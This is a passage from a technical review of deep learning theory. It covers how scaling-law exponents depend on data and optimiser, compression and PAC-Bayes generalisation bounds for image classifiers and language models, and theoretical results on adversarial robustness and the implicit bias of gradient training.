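| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for model size clearly depends on the data, while the exponent for data is fairly stable across the four kinds of text.

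The random walks also show that the exponents depend on the learner. The obvious way to learn a random walk is to count how often each point follows each other point. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated that this method's excess loss falls as $1/D$, an exponent of 1. The transformers had an exponent of only 0.75 on the same kind of data, so no formula based on the data alone could give the right exponent for both learners.

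Barkeshli and colleagues also found some evidence that the exponent for model size depends on how a network's initial weights and learning rates are scaled. On web text, it was about 0.5 with μP, a scaling that helps engineers transfer settings between models, and 0.35 with the standard scaling. Networks with two and four layers gave similar results under μP. But the standard runs also used larger batches and longer stretches of text, so the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

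### What the optimiser changes

A competing theory attributes the exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied what happens when one answer is almost certainly right. The model can then keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. If $b$ is the overall size of the weights in a simple one-layer model that already ranks the answers correctly, the loss is proportional to $1/b$. The gradient is then proportional to $1/b^2$, so under gradient descent

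$$\frac{db}{dt}\propto\frac1{b^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\propto t^{1/3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\propto t^{-1/3}$$

If every step uses new data, the amount of data is proportional to the number of steps $t$, so the exponent for data is also 1/3.

This calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with Adam or similar methods. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, compared seven optimisers on a one-layer model with 128 classes. They split the loss into a part that depends on the size of the weights and a part that comes from errors in their direction. With SGD, both parts fell with exponents of about 1/3. With Adam, the exponents were 0.48 for the size part and 0.08 for the direction part, so the total loss didn't follow a single power law.

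However, a single run isn't tuned for every amount of data. When Lee and colleagues chose the best learning rate and batch size for each amount, the exponent for data was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. As the amount of data grew, the best learning rate hardly changed for SGD but fell for Adam. They explain the agreement by a trade-off in which twice the exponent for size plus the exponent for direction is close to 1 across all seven optimisers. In this model, the optimiser therefore affects how fast the loss falls per step, but not the exponent for data after tuning.

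Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimiser had a lasting effect in a different model, linear regression on random features. With data roughly like natural language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly different weights affect the output. Doubling the model would remove 8% of the excess loss with the first method and 19% with the second. These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' because they concern model size instead of data and use a model without a softmax. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

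*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes to the architecture or the data affect the coefficients, such as $A$ and $B$, but not the exponents. The random walks are not a clear counterexample, because the theory requires one answer to be much more likely than the rest, and a random walk has about 13 equally likely next points on average. The exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted for real text are harder to reconcile with 1/3. Part of the difference may come from the fitting, since the rescaled curves in their main test don't subtract a constant like $E$. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, concludes that exponents aren't universal properties of the data and can depend on feature learning and on how researchers prepare the data.

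Several partial theories each give the right exponent in the setting they were developed for. Simon and colleagues judged that no framework can reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, and that still seems right. A good test of any such framework would be to predict the exponent for a new combination of text, architecture and optimiser before anyone trains the models.

### From average loss to particular behaviour

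A measured scaling law can be accurate for networks far too large for existing theorems to cover in much detail. It includes the joint effect of the data, architecture and optimiser without anyone having to describe it. But there is no proof that the curve continues beyond the largest run, and engineers have to measure it again if they change the training recipe.

Even an exact scaling law would reveal little about rare situations, because it describes the average loss. Suppose a certain kind of request accounts for one token in a million. If the loss on those tokens rose from 2 to 12, the probability of the right token would fall from about 14% to less than one in 100,000, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. In the Chinchilla example, the tenfold increase in weights and data lowered the average by 0.4, which would hide the change.

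Because the loss on a token can't be negative, the average limits how high the loss on a small share of tokens can be. But the limit is too weak to be a useful guarantee. If the average is 2.13, the loss on a millionth of the tokens could still average about two million. The average is even less informative about adversarial robustness, which depends on altered inputs that may never occur in the test data. Researchers could try to measure a separate law for each behaviour they care about, but Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate quantities don't seem to follow a simple law.

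## Accuracy guarantees computed for one trained network

Scaling laws predict the loss of a large model but don't guarantee it. Researchers can prove accuracy guarantees, but only for a single network after it has been trained. They can inspect the finished weights, so they don't have to predict what the optimiser will do. Most of these guarantees depend on how short a description of the network can be.

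### From bits to a guarantee

Describing a network in bits requires a code, a rule that turns strings of bits into networks. No network's string may be the beginning of another's, so that a decoder can detect where each string ends. If $K(h)$ is the number of bits in the string for network $h$, this restriction implies that the sum of $2^{-K(h)}$ over all networks is at most 1.

The values $2^{-K(h)}$ can therefore serve as the prior weights in the bound that Wilson recommends. With probability at least $1-p$, every network in the code then satisfies

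$$L_D(h)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln2+\ln(1/p)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds for all the networks at once, so it holds for the one that training produces. But the engineer must choose the code before seeing the training data. Otherwise they could train a network, assign it the codeword "1" and claim that it takes one bit to describe.

Even at 16 bits per weight, a ResNet-50 takes about 410 million bits. With ImageNet as the training set, the square root is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. With a description of 400,000 bits (49 kilobytes), the square root would be 0.33. A useful guarantee for this network therefore requires compressing it about a thousandfold without adding many training errors.

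### The probabilistic version

Some of those bits are unnecessary, because a network usually works just as well if its weights change slightly. Suppose a weight could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network performs equally well whenever that weight is between 0.31 and 0.33. This interval is one hundredth of the range, so specifying it takes only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, however many digits the weight has.

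PAC-Bayes bounds make use of this. They start from a probability distribution $P$ over networks, chosen before seeing the data, and a second distribution $Q$, chosen after training. The cost of moving from one to the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over networks drawn from $Q$. One standard version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/p)+2}{2n-1}}$$

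If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single network $h$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the result is almost the same as the description-length bound. If $Q$ is spread over many networks, the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from $Q$, which isn't quite the error of the network that SGD trained.

### From MNIST to ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples, including some with millions of weights. They started from a solution that SGD had found for MNIST digits sorted into two classes, then adjusted $Q$ to minimise the bound. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives their certified errors as 16% to 22%. Well-trained ordinary networks get fewer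 than 2% of MNIST digits wrong, even with all ten classes, so the bounds were far from tight. The bounds also held for the randomised networks that Dziugaite and Roy had built for the purpose, not for the SGD solutions themselves.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard tools to compress a MobileNet, a small convolutional network designed for phones. They set 67% of its weights to zero, rounded the rest to a short list of values and added random noise. This reduced the network's description from 5.93 megabytes to the equivalent of 350 kilobytes. The certified error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The pruned network's measured error on validation images was about 40%.

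Even this weak result required a sharper form of the theorem. With the square-root formula, 350 kilobytes would add about 88 percentage points to a training error of 35%, giving a vacuous bound above 100%. For LeNet-5, a network with 431,000 weights, Zhou and colleagues certified an error of at most 46% on all ten MNIST classes.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built the compression into the training. They wrote the weights as

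$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is now a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a short list of numbers. Training changes only $w$. A decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from the random seed, so the description only has to contain $w$ and a few settings. For CIFAR-10, $w$ had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. That takes at most about 9,800 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

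| Dataset | Error of guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, with part of the data used to choose $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

($P$ in the last heading is again the prior distribution.) These were large improvements, but people don't use the compressed networks. A standard ResNet misclassifies about 4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the certificate for its compressed substitute guarantees only that the error rate is at most 58.2%.

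The last column looks much better, and it includes the 16.6% that Wilson cites. For these figures, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, counted only the bits needed to describe later changes to it, and measured its error on the rest. They found that the best bounds came from making almost no later changes, in which case the guarantee reduces to an ordinary held-out test. Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that such bounds explain nothing about generalisation, because the learning has already happened before those changes are made.

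### What compression reveals about the data

The bounds in the fourth column are more informative because they cover everything the network learned from the training set. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was easier to compress and had the better bound. After they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network was harder to compress than the fully connected one and had the worse bound. So description length reflects the same joint effect of architecture and data that Zhang and Louis measured in test errors.

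With random labels, all the bounds were 100%, and a short calculation shows why. Random labels for $n$ images in ten classes contain $n\log_2 10$ bits of information. A network that reproduces them all is itself a description of them, so it almost always needs about that many bits. Putting this into the bound gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\ln 10}{2n}}=\sqrt{1.15}\approx1.07$$

which is vacuous for any $n$. The description-length bound can therefore tell true labels from random ones, which bounds based only on the architecture can't do.

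Changing the optimiser made little difference to the certified error. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a certified error of 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% when every step used all the data. On MNIST, the figures were 11.6% and 11.2%. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the randomness of SGD isn't needed to understand why networks generalise. This is reasonable, but bounds this loose could easily miss a difference of a few points in the true error. Lotfi and colleagues also tested only the compressed networks, and the restriction to a small random subspace may hide differences between optimisers.

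### Tight for the wrong reason?

Zhang and Louis, who showed that many other generalisation measures are fragile, also criticised this bound. They measured its two parts, the training error of the compressed network and the KL term, as the training set grew. The training error was large and rose towards the test error, while the KL term stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network already does badly on its training data, and that the bound reflects the quality of the compression more than it explains why the original network generalises.

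The published figures support the first part of this criticism. In the CIFAR-10 example, 1.2 kilobytes add about 26 points, so roughly 32 of the 58.2 points must be errors on the training images. The best ImageNet network took about 46 kilobytes, which adds 32 points at most, so it must have got more than 60% of its training images wrong. Ordinary networks, whose success on new images needs explaining, make few such errors.

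The second part seems weaker. A list of 3,500 numbers with seven possible values takes at most about 9,800 bits, however many images there are, so the length of the list largely determines the KL term. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the length separately for each dataset, the best descriptions took 0.4 kilobytes for MNIST, 4.1 for CIFAR-100 and about 46 for ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues had already argued that compressibility is itself evidence, since most functions have no short description. At most $2^{9{,}800}$ networks have descriptions as short as the CIFAR-10 network's. If the 50,000 labels were random, the probability that any of these networks got two-thirds of them right would be less than one in $2^{50{,}000}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the labels of photographs follow a simple pattern that convolutional networks can express.

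But this evidence covers only the third of a megabit or less that survives compression, not everything the original network learned. Getting the remaining third of the images right may depend on a different pattern from the one that gets two-thirds right. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, whereas larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

### Language models

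Language models pose two further problems. The loss on a token, $-\ln q$, has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text depend on each other. The usual solution to the first is to mix a little guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the mixture

$$q'=(1-\alpha)\,q+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

can never have a loss above $\ln(V/\alpha)$. For the second, theorists can treat whole documents as the independent examples, but language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

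Lotfi and other colleagues nevertheless obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models this way in 2024. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes their method as a hybrid of a random subspace and LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. It required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) says "cripples model performance".

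In a second 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues treated each token as a data point, which gave them far more data points. They bounded the average loss the model would have if each next token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same, so the guarantee does not cover new documents.

Finzi and colleagues improved this bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the number of bits per weight, the description length per token is about $C=(N/D)\,b\ln2$. The loss of the compressed and smoothed model is then at most

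$$\text{training loss}+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{loss from rounding}$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variation. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate these additions at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. (The units are nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits.) The total is about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2, so the certified loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. The true gap is tiny when a model sees each text only once.

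The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, after each weight was rounded to 4 bits. The largest model was left out because rounding failed on it. The bound applies to the rounded models rather than the originals, but engineers often run language models at about this precision, so the rounded models are much closer to their originals than the compressed image classifiers were to theirs. The bounds improved with size, mainly because larger models had less variable losses and rounding degraded their performance less. The two largest terms added in the bound, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, stayed the same, since at a fixed number of bits per weight they depend only on $N/D$.

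### Describing the training instead of the weights

At a fixed number of bits per weight, a billion weights take the same space however much the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A teacher model is trained on real text, and a student model is trained only on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches from a known random seed, and the teacher is used to select one. The description records only which candidate was selected. A decoder can then generate the same candidates, pick the same one and repeat the student's training exactly.

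Selecting from the student's candidates takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Suppose the student gives "a" and "b" each a 50% chance of being the next letter, while the teacher gives them 75% and 25%. Recording a particular letter drawn from the teacher takes about 0.81 bits on average. Selecting from the student's candidates takes about 0.19 bits per letter in a large batch. If the models agree completely, it takes only a small fixed number of bits.

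Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter descriptions to reach the same loss, so their bounds don't favour small networks as earlier ones did. They trained models with up to 247 million weights to predict one character at a time on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At 20 training characters per weight, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats per character. When every model was trained on two billion characters, the certified loss fell from 1.51 nats per character at 1.7 million weights to 1.38 at 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.6 nats. These figures aren't directly comparable to Finzi and colleagues' 1.8 nats per token, because a token usually contains several characters.

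On ordinary tokens, with models of up to a billion weights, the new bounds are tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. They are probably the best available for language models trained from scratch. But they apply to the student model, not to the teacher that learned from real text. Nobody has produced the full descriptions, because the search for each candidate takes time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between the models. Qiu and colleagues calculate only the descriptions' length, which is all the theorem needs. The guarantee still concerns new continuations of the training text.

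### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

All of these bounds come from compressing the network as if it were a file. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a network's accuracy by working out how it computes its answers. They trained 151 tiny transformers with one attention layer, each from a different seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. All inputs were equally likely, so the task distribution was known exactly, unlike that of photographs.

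The networks use a simple method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

One way to prove the accuracy is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention layer. Take the input 12, 7, 50, 30. If the network gives the right answer for every arrangement of 50, 30 and 12 that ends in 30, and for every such arrangement of 50, 30 and 7, then it must also be right for the original input. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, and assume the worst about everything else:

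| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Growth in cost if the range of numbers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 32 times |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 8 times |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 4 times |
| Also use cheaper limits on the errors in that pattern | 2 million | 31.6% | 4 times |

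The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, yet its guaranteed accuracy is less than five points lower. The proofs after it are only a little shorter but much weaker. Trying every input becomes impractical for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the number of cases by 64.

The shortest proofs give weak guarantees because they must allow for the small parts of the network that nobody understands all pushing towards the wrong answer at once. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the weight matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became vacuous. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small as they pass through a network. If so, guarantees will be much harder to prove for deeper networks. The networks they studied had only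 one attention layer and none of the non-linear layers that usually follow it.

Better explanations led to better bounds. Among proofs of the same type, the proved accuracy was generally higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test how accurate and how simple an explanation of a network is.

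### Where the data, architecture and optimiser go

The description-length bound contains only the training error, the number of examples and the number of bits needed to describe the network. The data, architecture and optimiser all affect the training error and the number of bits, but an engineer can't calculate their effects from the formula. To find out whether a different optimiser would give a better guarantee, the engineer has to train a second network, compress it and compare the two guarantees.

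Requential coding includes more of the training procedure. The decoder has to repeat the student's training, so it needs the architecture, the optimiser's settings and the seed. Qiu and colleagues still had to train the models to find out how long the description would be. Finzi and colleagues made the same point about their estimate of how much information a model absorbs, which they read off the training curve. The estimate shows that the amount is small but doesn't explain why.

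Compact proofs explain more about the finished network but even less about its training. They start from the weights and don't depend on the training examples or the optimiser. All 151 transformers learned to attend to larger numbers, but the proofs would be just as valid if someone had written the weights by hand.

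## How training decides whether a network is robust

A network with a proved error of 5% on new photographs could still get every one wrong after a tiny change to each, because the proof covers only unaltered photographs from the task distribution. Like accuracy, robustness to such changes depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser, but a choice that improves accuracy can leave robustness unchanged or make it worse.

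### Random noise and chosen changes

Networks withstand large random changes much better than small, deliberately chosen ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. For each image, they looked for a small change that altered the network's answer. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to several times its length. On CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives the median.

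| | CIFAR-10, two classes | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 95.8% | 70.8% |
| Images that a small chosen change can flip | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, flipped by random changes up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | not tested |
| Of these, flipped by random changes up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% |

Much of this follows from geometry. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at a distance $r$. A change chosen to cross the boundary can go straight towards it, so it only needs a length of $r$. If a change of length $10r$ has a random direction, the part of it that points towards the boundary is typically about $10r/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is about 18% of the distance for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and less than 3% for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

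However, 2,000 random changes of length $10r$ flipped 41% of the CIFAR-10 images, whereas with a flat boundary they would flip about one in 30,000. Either the real boundaries curve towards many of the images, or the attack missed some shorter changes.

Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images also did little to make the networks harder to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

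For some kinds of data, no robust classifier exists. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) gives the example of random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, labelled by hemisphere. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions, nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, and a small change can move it into the other hemisphere.

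Photographs don't seem to be like this. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that such limits would also apply to human vision, yet people easily recognise the altered images. If people can classify them robustly, the problem must lie in what networks learn.

### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues showed that a training set can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. In their main model, an input with label $y=\pm1$ is

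$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma z$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. The simplest learner averages $y_ix_i$ over its $n$ training examples, uses the result as its weights $w$, and classifies a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$.

Take 10,000 coordinates, let every entry of $\theta^*$ be 1 or $-1$, and let $\sigma=3$. After a single training example, the score $w\cdot x$ on a new input is on the correct side of zero by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can lower this margin by

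$$0.5\sum_{j}|w_j|\approx12{,}600$$

which is enough to flip nearly every new input. With nine training examples, the noise in the weights falls to a third of its former size. The attacker can then lower the margin by only about 5,800, so the answers stay correct.

The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. An attacker can choose the sign of the change in each coordinate so that the effects add up. To withstand changes of size $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, the learner must average away more of the noise, which takes about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues set $\sigma$ in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, about the highest level at which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Robust classification then takes about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

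A better learning algorithm would still need most of these extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\theta^*$ is random, every learner has robust error close to 50% when $n$ is below about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. With so few examples, the best estimate of each entry of $\theta^*$ is close to zero. An attacker can subtract this estimate from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. As far as anyone can tell from the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on them can separate the classes.

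How many more examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data, however. In a second model, every coordinate is either 1 or $-1$, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example.

Experiments supported this. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a convolutional network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed to make it robust, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. So the layer's benefit depended on the data, as the benefit of convolution did when Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels.

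Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack. The network correctly classified almost all of its altered training images but only 47% of altered test images, a generalisation gap of about 50 points. It correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images. The 47% was the best published result in 2018, so it isn't a guide to what current methods achieve.

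### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Robustness can also require a larger network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If a network outputs 1 on an image and has a Lipschitz constant of 10, no change to the image smaller than 0.1 can bring the output to zero.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant for networks that fit noisy data. Let the random part of the labels have variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that a network $f$ with $p$ weights fits $n$ examples with an average squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$. Then with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

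$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

This requires three assumptions:

- The weights are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the function only slightly.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits part of it.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs and random points on a sphere have this property.

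The proof considers one function at a time. Suppose the labels are random, with values of 1 and $-1$, and $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry $f$ can't often be near both 1 and $-1$, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can compute roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is then at most about

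$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Read literally, the law requires about 47 million weights for a Lipschitz constant of around 1, and a network with 470,000 weights would have a constant of at least about 10. But Mądry and colleagues had trained much smaller networks to be robust on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights, and reached 95% at about three million.

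Bubeck and Sellke suggest that $d$ should be the number of directions in which the images really vary. They put this number between 15 and 150, which gives one to ten million weights. That is closer to the experimental results, though the comparison is loose because the experiments measured accuracy on altered test images rather than a Lipschitz constant.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, while the networks that people had trained to be robust by 2021 had at most about a billion. If this is right, robust ImageNet networks may not have existed because nobody had trained a large enough one. But Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative, and their estimate assumes that the data has an effective dimension of a few thousand. They also cite a study that puts this dimension at about 40, which would lower the estimate to about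 560 million weights.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker limit of $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$, for any bounded data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original limit for some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the size of the network. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the law to common classification losses.

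The law doesn't depend on the optimiser, though it may not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. It also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights for a smooth fit may still learn a fragile one.

### How a preference for small weights can hurt

Theorists have proved that this happens in two-layer networks. Their proofs use a result of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to networks where multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$, trained with the usual classification losses. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, its weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of the problem

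$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\;\text{ for every training example}$$

Among the networks that fit the data with a margin of 1, training tends towards those with small weights, although the stationary point it approaches may not have the smallest possible weights.

In a linear classifier, this also maximises the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that the two goals can conflict once there is a hidden layer. In their example, each of $d$ training inputs has one coordinate equal to $\sqrt d$ and zeros elsewhere, and half of the inputs are positive. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both output exactly $y_i$ on every $x_i$:

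$$A(x)=\sum_j y_j\max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac{2}{d}\,x_j\cdot x-1\Big),\qquad B(x)=\sum_j y_j\max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac1d\,x_j\cdot x\Big)$$

In $A$, the $-1$ keeps each unit switched off until the input has moved a long way towards that unit's example. With $d=10{,}000$, flipping the answer takes a change of length at least 50. In $B$, the other units are exactly at their thresholds, so any movement towards their examples switches them on. Moving a positive input a distance of only 2.8 towards all 5,000 negative examples at once raises the output of each of their units by 0.0004. Together these units contribute $-2$, and the network's output falls from 1 to $-1$.

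The sum of squared weights in $B$ is about half that in $A$, mostly because $B$ doesn't need the $-1$ terms. A preference for small weights therefore favours $B$, the fragile network.

Vardi and colleagues proved that if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, every stationary point is fragile, regardless of the network's width and initial weights. The theorem requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, but in experiments the same kind of attack worked on much larger training sets. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To get close to a stationary point, they had to train until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far beyond normal practice.

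### Accurate because of the bias, fragile because of it

Their theorem concerns attacks on training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to new examples and shows that the same bias makes the network accurate. Its data come in $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster has a single label. For simplicity, let the centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length 1 and be exactly perpendicular.

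At a stationary point, the incoming weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues showed that the units that push the output towards the positive class, taken together, respond strongly to all the positive clusters, and likewise for the negative class. A new input overlaps strongly with the training inputs from its own cluster and hardly at all with the others, so the network classifies it correctly. The proof requires at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples, where $k$ is the number of clusters and $d$ is the input dimension. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this is the minimum for any learner, because it needs examples from every cluster. The network won't overfit badly even if it has far more weights than examples.

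The sensitivity to every cluster also makes the network fragile, as a linear classifier shows:

$$f(x)=\sum_{q=1}^k y_q\,\mu_q\cdot x$$

With 25 clusters, $f$ equals 1 at the centre of a positive cluster. If the input moves by 0.04 along each of the 25 centres, away from the positive ones and towards the negative ones, the output falls by $25\times0.04=1$ and reaches zero. The length of this move is only $0.04\times\sqrt{25}=0.2$, while the centres are 1.41 apart.

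Frei and colleagues proved that the trained networks fail in the same way even though they aren't linear. If both labels have a reasonable share of the clusters, a change of length about $1/\sqrt k$ flips the network's prediction on almost every new input. Apart from its sign, the direction of the change depends only on the data, so one attack works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training might produce. Attacks on practical networks often transfer in this way too.

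A robust network of the same kind exists, with one hidden unit per cluster and negative terms like those in $A$. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust. The fragility therefore comes from the combination of this architecture, this loss and gradient training, since the data and the number of weights both allow a robust network.

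### Changing the activation function

The fragility can disappear if the hidden units respond differently. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied nearly the same clustered data but replaced each unit's output with

$$\frac{\max(0,\;w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary unit. With $p=3$, a unit still responds strongly to inputs in its own direction but hardly at all to others. They expected training to find a classifier with units for individual clusters:

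$$F(x)=\sum_{\text{positive }q}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot x)^3-\sum_{\text{negative }q}\max(0,\;\mu_q\cdot x)^3$$

With the same 25 clusters, 13 of them positive, the same change of length 0.2 to a positive input lowers its overlap with its own centre from 1 to 0.96, which is 0.88 when cubed. Its overlap with each negative centre rises to 0.04, which is 0.000064 when cubed, so all 12 together contribute less than 0.001 and the answer stays positive. Min and Vidal proved that this classifier withstands changes of length up to almost 0.71. No classifier could do much better, because 0.71 is half the distance between two centres.

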